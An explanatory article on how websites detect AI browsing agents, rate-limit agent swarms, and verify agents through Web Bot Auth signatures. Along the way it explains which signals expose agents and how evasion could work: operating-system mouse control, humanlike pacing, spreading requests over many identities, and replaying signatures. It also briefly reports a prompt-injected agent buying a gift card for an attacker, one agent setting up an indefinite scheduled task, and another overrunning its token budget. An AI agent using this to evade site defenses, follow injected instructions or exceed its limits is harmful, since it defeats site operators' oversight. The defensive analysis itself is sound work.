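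The researchers recorded 1,025 agent sessions in which Claude used Chrome for ten tasks, such as filling in forms, logging in, and dragging and dropping. Claude worked through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser. The researchers trained four detectors only on human and bot sessions, then tested them on the agent sessions.

| Detector | Agent sessions classed as human |
|---|---|
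| Neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. The transformer, here applied to a table of features, is the type of neural network used in language models. The other neural network misclassified about 400 agent sessions as human. Both networks gave agents an average bot probability of 63%, not far above the 50% cutoff.

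XGBoost classified every agent as a bot, but Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because the agents lacked the scrolling and mouse events that people normally produce. A perfect score is also useful only to a site that wants to keep agents out, as with the CAPTCHA benchmarks.

The researchers then added a third label, "agent". They trained three types of model ten times each, with a different random selection of the data each time. None of the 30 runs misclassified an agent session. But all the runs drew on the same 1,025 sessions, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments.

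Adding the label also meant adding examples of agents to the training data. The two-label detectors had no such examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the label itself. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data marked them as bots. A separate label is still useful because it lets the site apply different rules to agents and bots.

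### What gave the agents away

Two features were enough for the detector to find every agent: how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied. The researchers had expected agents to pause while the model reasoned and then act in a burst, but the four features they designed to capture this rhythm were unnecessary.

Playwright sends clicks to the browser as commands, so the usual pointer movements don't come first, and each click lasts less than 2 milliseconds. Its scrolling produces no mouse-wheel events. Agents acting through Playwright remained detectable even when researchers gave them humanlike mouse paths.

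The detector therefore recognizes browser-automation software rather than a language model's reasoning. A thief's simple Playwright script might get the same "agent" label as an honest shopping assistant. The study can't rule this out, because its bots were synthetic. An agent that controls the mouse through the operating system would not leave the same traces, and the researchers expect it would probably escape detection.

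All the agent sessions came from Claude and Playwright, so the perfect score may not apply to other agents or tools. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who didn't type or scroll, so the detector could have learned that anyone who types is an agent. The detector still found every agent after the researchers removed the typing and scrolling features, which makes this explanation less likely. But they had no data from people doing the same tasks as the agents.

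### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent*, published in May 2026, compares AI agents with human users. Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped or replied to a forum post. They ran 1,000 trials with each of seven agents: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who produced 546 sessions.

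They then trained a classifier to tell the seven agents and people apart. The table gives its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The last column shows the score when they trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

| Features | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device | 0.82 | – |
| Behavior | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
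| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The classifier used behavior to identify visitors almost perfectly on familiar tasks, but it was much less accurate on a new task. In some of the errors it may have confused two agents, so the scores don't show how many people it would flag. They do suggest that a baseline built from behavior on a shop's product pages may not suit its returns form.

Browser and device features helped on new tasks, perhaps partly because the study's agents ran on a few test machines or on their operators' servers, while the students used their own computers. These features would probably help less if a customer and her agent shared a laptop and browser.

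The classifier also took about three minutes to reach its best score when it used only behavioral features, and most of the agents had finished by then. With both sets of features, it took about one minute, which may be fast enough to stop a purchase but not to stop a visitor from copying a few pages.

Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free bot controls on the same site. Their own classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus was listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself.

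The comparison favored the researchers' classifier because it had been trained on the same seven agents on the same site. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target AI crawlers, and its paid products use more behavioral data. The result should concern small sites that rely on the free plan, but it doesn't measure Cloudflare's best detection.

### Telling one agent from another

A site might want to know which agent is visiting so that it can, for example, admit one company's agent and limit another's. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a site can tell in *Whose Agent Are You?*, using six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits to a site with unusual features, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel.

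Behavior alone was enough to identify the source of every agent and human session correctly. Network data was less accurate, at 77% using the way a browser sets up an encrypted connection and 82% using the technical headers it sends with each request. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same in this data, and neither method correctly identified a single Gemini session.

The perfect result may depend on the test site. The features included which pages each visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. A real store has no such exercises, so its classifier would have less information to use. A store also has to decide early in a visit, and after three requests the F1 score was only a little over 0.6.

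Unlike *FP-Agent*, Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer between clicks and typed text one character at a time. The findings probably differ because the two studies ran different versions of the products, with different software between the model and the browser. A rule that identifies agents by a jumping pointer would already miss some agents.

Even a correct attribution identifies only the software, not whose account the agent is allowed to use. Two services built on the same system could also look identical.

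None of the three studies tested Muse, which sent 59% of agent requests in October 2026, according to a HUMAN Security count cited in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026).

### An agent exposed by a browser update

A group of sessions can look odd even when each one looks normal. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Cequence's November 2026 report. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a major telecom carrier's website.

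Requests from the agent grew within three weeks from about 100 a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed multi-factor checks, viewed bills and added phones to shopping carts. It didn't identify itself as an agent, and its browser looked like an ordinary desktop browser.

Then a new browser version came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. One would expect this if a single operator had updated all its cloud browsers together.

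The new version wouldn't have been suspicious in a single session. But if 10% of customers had updated after two days, the chance that 20 unrelated customers would all have it would be 0.1 to the power of 20, which is practically zero. Cequence needed a way to group the sessions before it could see this pattern. An operator could avoid the pattern by updating its browsers gradually, and an agent in the user's own browser would get the new version when the user did.

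Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious. The carrier let the traffic continue but kept monitoring it. Once the carrier knew the visitor was an agent, it still had to decide whether the agent was doing anything wrong.

### Asking whether a session is abusive

Several companies now recommend focusing mainly on whether a visitor's behavior is abusive. Worley, who works at the fraud-prevention company SEON, argues that sorting visitors into humans and bots no longer fits the traffic. Lee and Elmore at Cloudflare, who also recommend focusing on abuse, distinguish risk, which is how likely a particular action is to be harmful, from trust, which a visitor builds up over time.

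The two questions can give different answers, as in these hypothetical sessions:

| Session | "Is this human?" | "Is this session abusive?" |
|---|---|---|
| An agent compares boots and buys a pair for its user | Flags it | Lets it through |
| A thief logs in by hand and changes the delivery address | Lets it through | Asks the owner to confirm |
| A script tries 5,000 stolen passwords | Flags it | Flags it |
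| An agent follows a prompt injection and buys a gift card for an attacker | Flags it | May let it through |

Cequence advises sites to judge visitors by what they do during a session, Pogorelec reports. A visitor that opens only the sign-in page and fails every login is abusing the site, whatever it calls itself. Cequence saw this behavior from an impostor using a well-known agent's name. Sites should save extra checks for sensitive steps, such as making a payment or changing who receives one.

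This would leave most agents alone. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, while about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Bot scores can also miss the sessions that are most important to catch. At one consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of them had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection.

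Cequence also sells a tool for blocking single actions instead of whole agents. In Lagonsin's example, an agent that usually checks order status suddenly starts collecting prices and stock levels for the entire catalog. The site can stop those requests and still answer questions about the order. For a sensitive change, it can ask the account holder to confirm on their own device.

Anomaly detection still needs a baseline, and abnormal behavior isn't always harmful. One travel company blocked nearly a fifth of Muse's requests because they seemed abnormal. In many of its sessions on customers' sites, Muse browsed products and left without buying, as price scrapers and many shoppers do. The site has to judge a visitor's purpose from its requests, but an honest agent comparing prices can make the same requests as a competitor's scraper.

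### Precursor

Cloudflare presents Precursor as part of this change and began rolling it out to all customers on July 13, 2026, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Precursor adds a small script to a site's pages. The script records pointer movement, keystroke timing, and when the page is visible or a field is active, and sends this data to Cloudflare at regular intervals.

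Cloudflare then checks the signals against one another. For example, keystrokes should occur only while a text field is active. The evidence builds up over the session, so a visitor can't erase it by reloading the page. Lee and Elmore report 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 sites, and they write that suspicious behavior often starts mid-session.

Longer observation gives Precursor more data but doesn't by itself change what it is meant to detect. Elmore and Wolters describe its purpose as distinguishing human traffic from automated or agentic traffic. The results feed into Cloudflare's bot score, where a low number still means the traffic is automated, not that it is harmful.

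According to Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation, some new users should expect more traffic with scores below 30. If a site blocks everything under 30, turning Precursor on could therefore cause it to block more honest agents. To judge whether a session is abusive, the site owner has to combine the score with rules about what visitors are doing.

### Agents that behave more like people

The differences between agents and people in these studies may not last. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents tried to avoid detection by default, but they expect future agents to imitate people more closely. False alarms give even honest developers a reason to make their agents look human.

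The effort of imitating a person over a whole session probably deters some attackers for now. But much of that effort goes into writing the software, which many people can then share. Acting at human speed also takes longer. At five characters a second, a 500-character message takes 100 seconds to type, compared with about eight at Browser Use's speed. The delay would annoy a user waiting for an answer, but an attacker can run more sessions at once.

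Checks on what a session does should hold up better, because a program that tries thousands of stolen passwords still has to submit them, however naturally it moves the mouse. These checks are less useful against an attacker who needs only one login and one payment, since there is much less activity to detect.

### The cost in privacy

A detector that watches whole sessions has to record every visitor, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots* calls Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring in visitors' browsers. Cloudflare says that the script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys people press, and that it doesn't link the data to accounts or lasting profiles.

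Those limits reduce the harm, but they depend on Cloudflare's choices. Behavioral data can reveal a lot even without names or text. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which browsing behavior removed 78% to 85% of a user's anonymity within the first minute of a session. A company that collected similar data could use it to recognize individuals, and visitors would struggle to tell whether it did.

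### People who don't match the baseline

Some human activity also looks like an agent's. Someone who navigates by keyboard produces no mouse movement. A password manager fills a field in one step, as Claude for Chrome did. A traveler can trigger both the device check and the login-hours check.

The studies provide little evidence of how often detectors would flag such people. Wang and colleagues' human participants were all undergraduates, and the final test included about 109 of their 546 sessions. The best classifier made no mistakes on those sessions, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%, or 27,000 false alarms per million human visits. The uncertainty is larger than this because each student contributed several sessions.

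In the Munich study, the three-label detectors misclassified 0.7% to 1.5% of human sessions, almost always as bots. That would be 7,000 to 15,000 of every million human visits, although the rate depends partly on the study's synthetic bots. An extra check would be a small nuisance for most people, but someone who always navigates by keyboard could face one on every visit.

### Requests that never load a page

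All the page signals disappear when an agent sends its requests directly to an API, because there is no pointer to track and no page in which a script could run. The three crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested didn't run scripts, so they produced no behavioral data. Their network traces still revealed them as crawlers, but showed only which software was making the requests.

Cloudflare warns in its documentation for *Precursor* that the check page can interfere with API requests from programs other than browsers. It advises sites that serve both browsers and other programs to turn the page off for their APIs or require it only on sensitive web pages. This is sensible, because a legitimate program can't complete a check made for a browser. But if the API allows the same actions as the website, an attacker can avoid Precursor by using the API.

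Defenders can still see which account made each request, in what order and with what results. Compare the Cloud's *Cequence Launches Behavioural Bot Detection and Biometric Verification Built for Agentic AI* describes the product Intent Graph, which models what a visitor does regardless of how it reached the application. API requests can reveal that a caller has failed 400 logins or requested every price in the catalog, but they give much less warning about a single, correctly formatted payment from a stolen account.

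## Rate limits when one person can run many agents

A rate limit caps how many requests a client may send in a given time. It works on both web pages and APIs because it only counts requests. But it still depends on an assumption about people, since whoever sets the limit has to decide what counts as one sender and how much one sender could reasonably need.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use a token bucket. The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of words that a language model reads. The bucket holds up to B tokens and refills at a rate of r tokens per minute until it is full. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the server delays or rejects further requests. In T minutes, a client can use at most the B tokens it started with plus the rT tokens that arrive in the meantime:

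requests in time T ≤ B + rT

With B = 20 and r = 60, a client can send 20 requests at once, but no more than 620 in ten minutes.

Site owners use rate limits to protect capacity and to slow down abuse, such as testing stolen passwords. A single limit on all traffic is enough to protect capacity, because a server that can handle 5,000 requests a second has to stay below that number whoever sends them. Slowing down abuse requires a separate limit for each sender, which works only if one address or account stands for about one person working at human speed. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives the example of ordering a pizza, where a person might make five clicks ten seconds apart and an agent in a data center could send all five requests within a second.

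### Three invented cases

Suppose a site allows each address or account 60 requests a minute, with a bucket small enough that bursts don't matter.

A user asks an agent to research a purchase. The agent starts 40 subagents, or helper agents, and each fetches 25 pages from the site, for a total of 1,000. With no rate limit, the subagents work at the same time and finish in 50 seconds, at two seconds a page. If they share one account limited to about one page a second, the job takes about 17 minutes. That is annoying but bearable, since a person opening one page a minute would need almost 17 hours.

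An operator runs agents for 10,000 users from a single address. If the users shared the rate limit equally, each would get one request every 2.8 hours. In practice, two or three busy users would use up the limit and everyone else would get error messages.

If a site limits each identity to 60 requests a minute, an attacker with 500 identities can send 59 from each, or 29,500 in all, without reaching the limit. At that rate, testing a million stolen passwords takes 34 minutes. If the site cuts the limit to 30, the attacker can double the number of identities, but a legitimate research job that sends 1,000 requests from one identity now takes 33 minutes instead of 17.

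Rate limits already cause problems for people who share an IP address. Internet providers that are short of addresses often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users* that Cloudflare's customers rate-limit shared addresses three times as often as others, yet on average only 7% of requests from a shared address looked automated, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Shared addresses are especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so the mistaken limits mostly affect people in poorer countries.

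### When agents set off other agents

A limit on each sender also does not stop the total from growing. Suppose each agent sends five requests for every one it receives. The first agent sends 5 requests, their recipients send 25, and the next two levels send 125 and 625. That makes 780 requests, although no agent has sent more than five. A fifth level would add 3,125.

One remedy is a hop count, a number that travels with the request. Each agent lowers it by one before passing the request on, and doesn't forward a request that arrives with a zero. Internet packets have carried a similar number for decades so that they can't circle forever. A hop count that allows two levels would stop this cascade after 30 messages. But it limits only the number of levels, so agents that each sent 50 messages would still produce 2,550.

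A shared budget caps the total number of messages. Suppose the first agent may cause 100 messages. It sends five and splits the remaining 95 equally among the recipients, giving each 19. Each recipient sends five messages and divides its remaining 14 among the agents it wrote to. Those 25 agents can send 70 messages between them, which brings the total to 5 + 25 + 70 = 100, however the agents divide the work.

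*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the general rule. If agent A uses c_A itself and hands out budgets to its subagents, the rule requires:

c_A + (sum of the subagents' budgets) ≤ B_A

An agent without subagents stays within its own budget. Its parent's total is what the parent used itself plus at most what it gave its subagents, which is no more than the parent's budget. The same holds at each level up to the first agent, so the whole tree stays within the original budget. Retries draw on the same budget, so they can't push the total over it.

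The proof assumes that no agent exceeds its own budget, which is harder to guarantee. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested budgets on a team of three agents that researched 50 topics, and the team never allocated more than its total budget. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 language-model tokens had used 56,000 before the system stopped it. To prevent this, the system would have to reserve, before each step, the most tokens that step could use.

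The budget also can't be a plain number in a message, because an agent with 95 left could write "95" in all five of its requests. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore proposes that agents transfer credit instead of copying it, and that the system keep track of it even when an agent crashes. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each subagent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and allows at most five levels by default. *Bounded Agents* (2026) leaves the counting to software that the agents can't change, and also caps things other than cost, such as irreversible actions.

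All of these designs need a checkpoint that every agent must go through, which the operator of a closed system can provide. Outside such a system, a stranger's agent could discard the budget it received and start a fresh request, leaving the recipient with only an ordinary limit on that sender.

### Loops that ran too long

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a small-scale case of two agents keeping each other busy. A researcher who owned neither agent told each to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One agent also set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

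The loop used fewer than five tokens a minute, so no sensible rate limit would have stopped it, but a total budget or an end date would have. The researchers staged it after an earlier exchange between agents appeared to be a real loop, and the owner panicked and shut one agent down. That exchange turned out not to be a loop, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

In a separate test, a researcher overloaded an email server with ten emails carrying attachments of about 10 MB each. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have allowed all ten.

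In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for loops in source code instead. Their software scanned 6,549 public agent projects and reported 74 possible endless loops, of which they confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Popular tools for building agents already let developers limit the number of steps, but developers had left the limit out, set it too high to matter, or put it where it didn't cover the code that repeats. In one project, the program called the model again whenever its output included a web search request, and each round made the next input longer. These faults could cause runaway loops, but the scan doesn't measure how often they have.

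The 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 are the largest case, though they weren't stuck in a loop. Their 70,000 messages and files averaged about 58 per agent over several days, a rate that few per-agent limits would have caught. None of these cases involved a cascade between different companies' agents, so that danger is still mostly theoretical.

### What a limit can attach to

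The attacker with 500 identities succeeds because identities are easy to get. Mozilla (2026) argues that a rate limit makes sense only if it is tied to something an attacker can't easily get more of. The resources a limit could be tied to differ in how scarce they are and in whom the limit would hurt.

| Limit on each | How an attacker gets more | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rents addresses | People and agents who share one |
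| Key or account | Opens accounts | New users, if signing up gets harder |
| Operator | Spreads requests over several operators | Honest users of a busy operator, and new operators with no track record |
| User | Opens accounts with a careless operator | Users whom sites can now recognize |
| Unit of money | Pays | People with little money |
| Unit of computing | Rents faster machines | People with slow devices |

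To limit each operator, a site needs the operator to sign its requests, so that nobody else can use up its allowance. To limit each user, the site also needs an ID for each user, such as Cloudflare's Hashed User ID. An operator's users then no longer share one allowance, but the site has to trust the operator not to invent users.

Limits based on computing come in two forms. A site can deduct more tokens for requests that cause more work, say 20 for a search and one for a stored page, which would have helped the email server. Or it can make the sender's machine complete a calculation before each request. If that takes one second on one processor core, the attacker needs about 490 cores to keep up 29,500 requests a minute. At an assumed rental price of 4 cents per core-hour, those cores would cost about $20 an hour, probably too little to deter a profitable attack. Someone with an old phone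 might wait several seconds for every page.

### Counting users without identifying them

Anonymous credentials let a site limit each user without learning who the user is. In Cloudflare's account, the simplest version works like this:

1. The user logs in to the agent's operator, which allows each user, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. The user's software generates a random string, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer.
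3. The issuer signs the disguised string without seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original string.
5. The agent gives the string and the signature to a website. The site checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used the string before.

The issuer never saw the string, so it can't tell which user is visiting the site, even if the two share their records. The site can still rely on each user getting no more than 100 tokens an hour.

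Each of these tokens requires its own exchange with the issuer, can't safely be used on more than one site, and can't be withdrawn after an attack. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, are considering two replacements.

With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer signs once and the user's software derives up to N visits to each site from that signature. Cloudflare measured 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC good for 1,000 visits, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 of the faster kind of single-use token. But checking each visit takes 0.74 milliseconds instead of 0.06, so issuing the ARC and checking all 1,000 visits takes nearly five times as much server computing time. An ARC also can't be withdrawn once it has been issued.

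Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) add a hidden credit balance to the agent's credential. The agent proves that it has enough credit for a request without revealing its balance. The site then subtracts credit and returns an updated credential. It can subtract more for a suspicious request, or cut the agent off by not returning a credential. The agent has to wait for each update before its next request, so the 40 subagents in the research job couldn't use one credential at the same time.

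A user also needs a way to get the first credential. Mozilla describes a proposal called PACT, which it began sketching with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026. Under PACT, a company that already has a relationship with the user, such as a VPN provider with paying subscribers, vouches for them. The website, or a service acting for it, exchanges this endorsement for a credential without learning which company gave it. An agent can carry its user's credential, and an operator can vouch for its own agents.

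How well this stops the attacker depends on the price of an endorsement. 500 identities cost $2,500 if each endorsement requires a $5 subscription, but almost nothing if a free account is enough. The site can't distinguish between the two kinds of endorsement, so it has to give every newcomer the access it would give someone with the weakest endorsement it accepts.

Anonymity also removes some defenses. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same technique to bots and lists its limits. A site can't ban a particular bot or audit what it did, and patterns such as mass password testing become harder to see. Two bots that visit different sites can pool their allowances. The proposal is an early draft with little security analysis so far.

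People without a subscription, a phone contract or a long-standing account may have no one to vouch for them. In Mozilla's design they would get CAPTCHAs or a login page, as they do today. Small operators would have to satisfy the companies that sites trust and register separately with each one. Rescorla and Barnes expect that if a small site ran its own registration, bots would not register. Privacy is the main gain, though a company that vouches for only a few users can't hide them very well.

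### Paying for each request

Splitting requests among 500 identities can get around a limit tied to identity, but it doesn't reduce the total cost when each request has a price. At an invented price of 0.1 cents per request, the research job costs $1 and could finish as fast as the site can serve it. The attacker would pay $29.50 a minute, or $1,000 to test a million passwords. The attack would lose money if it earned less than $1,000, but the price would hardly deter an attacker who expected to earn $50,000.

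The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed the x402 protocol, which builds payment into ordinary web requests. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the site answers a request with a demand for payment, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the site returns the content with a receipt. A separate service can check and settle the payment, so the site doesn't have to handle cryptocurrency. The payments use stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes a version that adds up many small charges and settles them together.

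On August 4, 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper explains that the account owner puts money in an Account Wallet and creates Virtual Wallets for agents. Each Virtual Wallet can have an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. If all the subagents on a job draw on one Virtual Wallet holding $10, they can't spend more than $10 in total, even in a runaway cascade. This shared budget works even when the parties don't know each other, at least for services that charge.

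At the announcement, users could only reserve a name for their wallet. Cloudflare's system for sellers was later in a closed beta for US companies. Cloudflare lists the investing site Stocktwits among the companies using it to charge agents. It is too early to tell whether payment reduces abuse.

Prices are hardest on people with little money. A student who ran the $1 research job every day would pay about $30 a month for pages that a person can read for free. The site could give everyone a free allowance, but then it would again have to identify which agents belong to the same person. Papper acknowledges a similar problem with free trials, which are hard to offer when one person can start dozens of agents.

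Small sites could earn money from agents without building a payment system, but they would depend on Cloudflare or a similar company to collect it. Small agent operators would have to pay the charges themselves or pass them on to users.

According to Fortune (2026), users fund the wallet by bank transfer and may remain pseudonymous to sellers. But stablecoin payments are usually recorded on a public ledger, so anyone who links a wallet to a person could also see that wallet's other payments.

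### Queues for declared agents

A site can also make agents wait instead of turning them away. Lee and Elmore describe a planned Cloudflare feature that queues legitimate automated visitors, such as shopping agents, when there are too many of them. Cloudflare expected to release it toward the end of 2026.

To plan for such visitors, a site needs to know how much traffic to expect. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish a file describing their agents. The file could state, for example, that an agent averages ten requests a second with a maximum of 100, and that it slows down when a site returns the standard "too many requests" error. The draft hasn't settled the format for either statement, and nothing in the file forces an agent to follow it.

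Queues work well for short bursts, but if agents keep sending 1,200 requests a minute to a site that serves 600, the backlog grows by 600 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait ten minutes. A single queue would also let one large operator delay everyone else. Giving each operator or user a separate turn fixes that, but it gives an attacker with 500 identities 500 turns.

Queues burden poor users less than prices do, because waiting costs no money. But queues are harder on small operators if sites reserve the faster queue for agents they recognize. An operator must also identify itself to join that queue, which reveals the service a visitor is using but not necessarily the visitor's name.

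### A cap on scientific papers

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, recently lost the human speed limit it had relied on. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that volunteer moderators only had to slow down the few people far above it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter month brought almost 9,000 support tickets.

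On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) adds that nobody may have more than three active submissions at once and that rejected papers count toward the total. The monthly cap alone would let someone submit two papers on October 31 and two more the next day, which the limit on active submissions partly prevents.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that total submissions still rose in October, up 4.4% from September to a record 42,152. Monthly growth had averaged a little under 3% over the previous two years.

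The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The day after it began, the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors submit. A group of ten could post 20 papers a month that way. How many groups do this is not yet publicly known, and the total could also have risen because more people submitted one or two papers each. At two papers per person, 21,076 submitters would be enough to produce all 42,152 submissions.

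A cap on each submitter doesn't limit total submissions when the number of submitters can grow. Still, one month can't show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen even more without it. It may also have stopped a few people from flooding the moderators, which is a reasonable goal.

Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteers have to moderate submissions, and that it holds back researchers who use AI to do good work faster. Her complaint resembles that of the user with 40 subagents, whose work is honest but faster than the limit allows. arXiv could raise the cap for submitters with a good record, though new researchers would then wait longer than established ones.

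## Proving which agent is calling and for whom

A site that sets limits for each operator or user first has to know which one is behind a request. It can guess from the sender's wording, pace or mouse movements, or it can ask for proof. Shops have more and more reason to ask for proof. Meta reports that 10 million people in the US downloaded the app for its agent Muse within 40 days, and that purchases averaged more than $200 (cited in Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*).

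A request from an agent raises four questions:

- Which key signed the request?
- Who operates the agent?
- Who is its user?
- What did the user allow?

Identifying an agent, checking its permission, and finding out who gave that permission are separate tasks, and a site can do one without the others. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request tells a site very little about whether to allow it. A site can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it, much as a theater accepts a ticket without asking who bought it.

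### A name that anyone can copy

Many agents identify themselves in the User-Agent header, the line of text where a browser or other program gives its name. Any program can put any name there.

In one week of October 2026, attackers posing as a widely used consumer agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times. They used each visit to try stolen usernames and passwords on the sign-in page, and each ended in an error. Pogorelec reports that they made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

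If the marketplace had trusted the name, it would have let the whole attack through, but blocking the name would have turned away the real agent's customers. A rate limit might not have helped either, since the visits averaged only 41 a minute.

Network addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish lists of the ones they use. But most operators rent addresses from cloud companies, so it is often unclear who is using one at a given moment. An operator could instead agree on a password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

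### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces the copied name with a digital signature. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. For a message m, the signer computes a signature σ, and the receiver checks it:

σ = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, σ) = valid or invalid

If anyone changes m, the check fails. Producing a valid σ without the private key would take far more computing than anyone has.

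Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure in a draft standard for the IETF. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. In the usual case it has six steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its website.
2. When the agent wants a page, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the site's hostname or the page's full address, plus the web address that leads to the operator's keys.
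3. The software adds the time, an expiry time, an ID for the key and the label "web-bot-auth", and signs all of this together.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers.
5. The site fetches the key file, unless it has a recent copy, and picks the key with the matching ID. It then checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. The site decides whether to serve the request.

A request for a page about boots might look like this, with the key ID and signature shortened:

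```
GET /boots/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796428800;
                 expires=1796429100;
                 keyid="poqkLG...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5...:
```

The "Signature-Agent" header gives the address used to find the keys. "Signature-Input" lists the signed parts, where "@authority" means the hostname, shop.example. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for 300 seconds. The last header holds σ.

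Sites recognize the agent by the address of its key file, not by the key, so an operator can replace its keys regularly without losing its reputation. An attacker can write a famous agent's address in the header, but the file at that address won't contain the attacker's key, so the check fails.

An attacker could still impersonate a famous agent if a site stores keys by ID alone. The attacker first publishes a key at its own address and sends a properly signed request, so the site stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names the famous agent's address. The site finds the stored key, verifies the signature, and credits the request to the famous agent. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key together with the address it came from.

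They also advise sites to separate requests that fail the check from requests they can't check, perhaps because the operator's key file is offline. Otherwise, an outage at one operator would make all its agents look like impostors.

### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI agents, promised more than a signature proves when it adopted Web Bot Auth, writing that it could now "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents".

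A signature can also be reused until it expires. The one in the sample covers only the hostname and the key address, so anyone who copies it, say from a leaked server log, can attach it to other requests to shop.example for the next five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. At 60 requests a minute, a thief could send 300 requests in five minutes and 86,400 in a day. The agent can limit the signature to one page and one type of request, and the site can ask for a single-use random number, but the draft requires neither.

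The signature does not have to cover the body of a request, where an order's details usually go. If a compromised relay changed the delivery address on an order, the signature would still be valid. An agent can prevent this by signing a hash of the body. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests have no body, and because agents would have to hold each body in memory before sending it.

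If someone steals the key itself, the operator can only remove it from the file and wait. The example file in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a site that fetched the file just before the removal would accept the stolen key for almost a day afterward.

Delegation is outside the draft's scope. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. The signatures prove that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

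### Who signs so far

Web Bot Auth is in use, although the standard isn't finished. A working group approved the first official version of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) on September 1, 2026, according to the document's history. That version expires on March 5, 2027, unless the group replaces it sooner.

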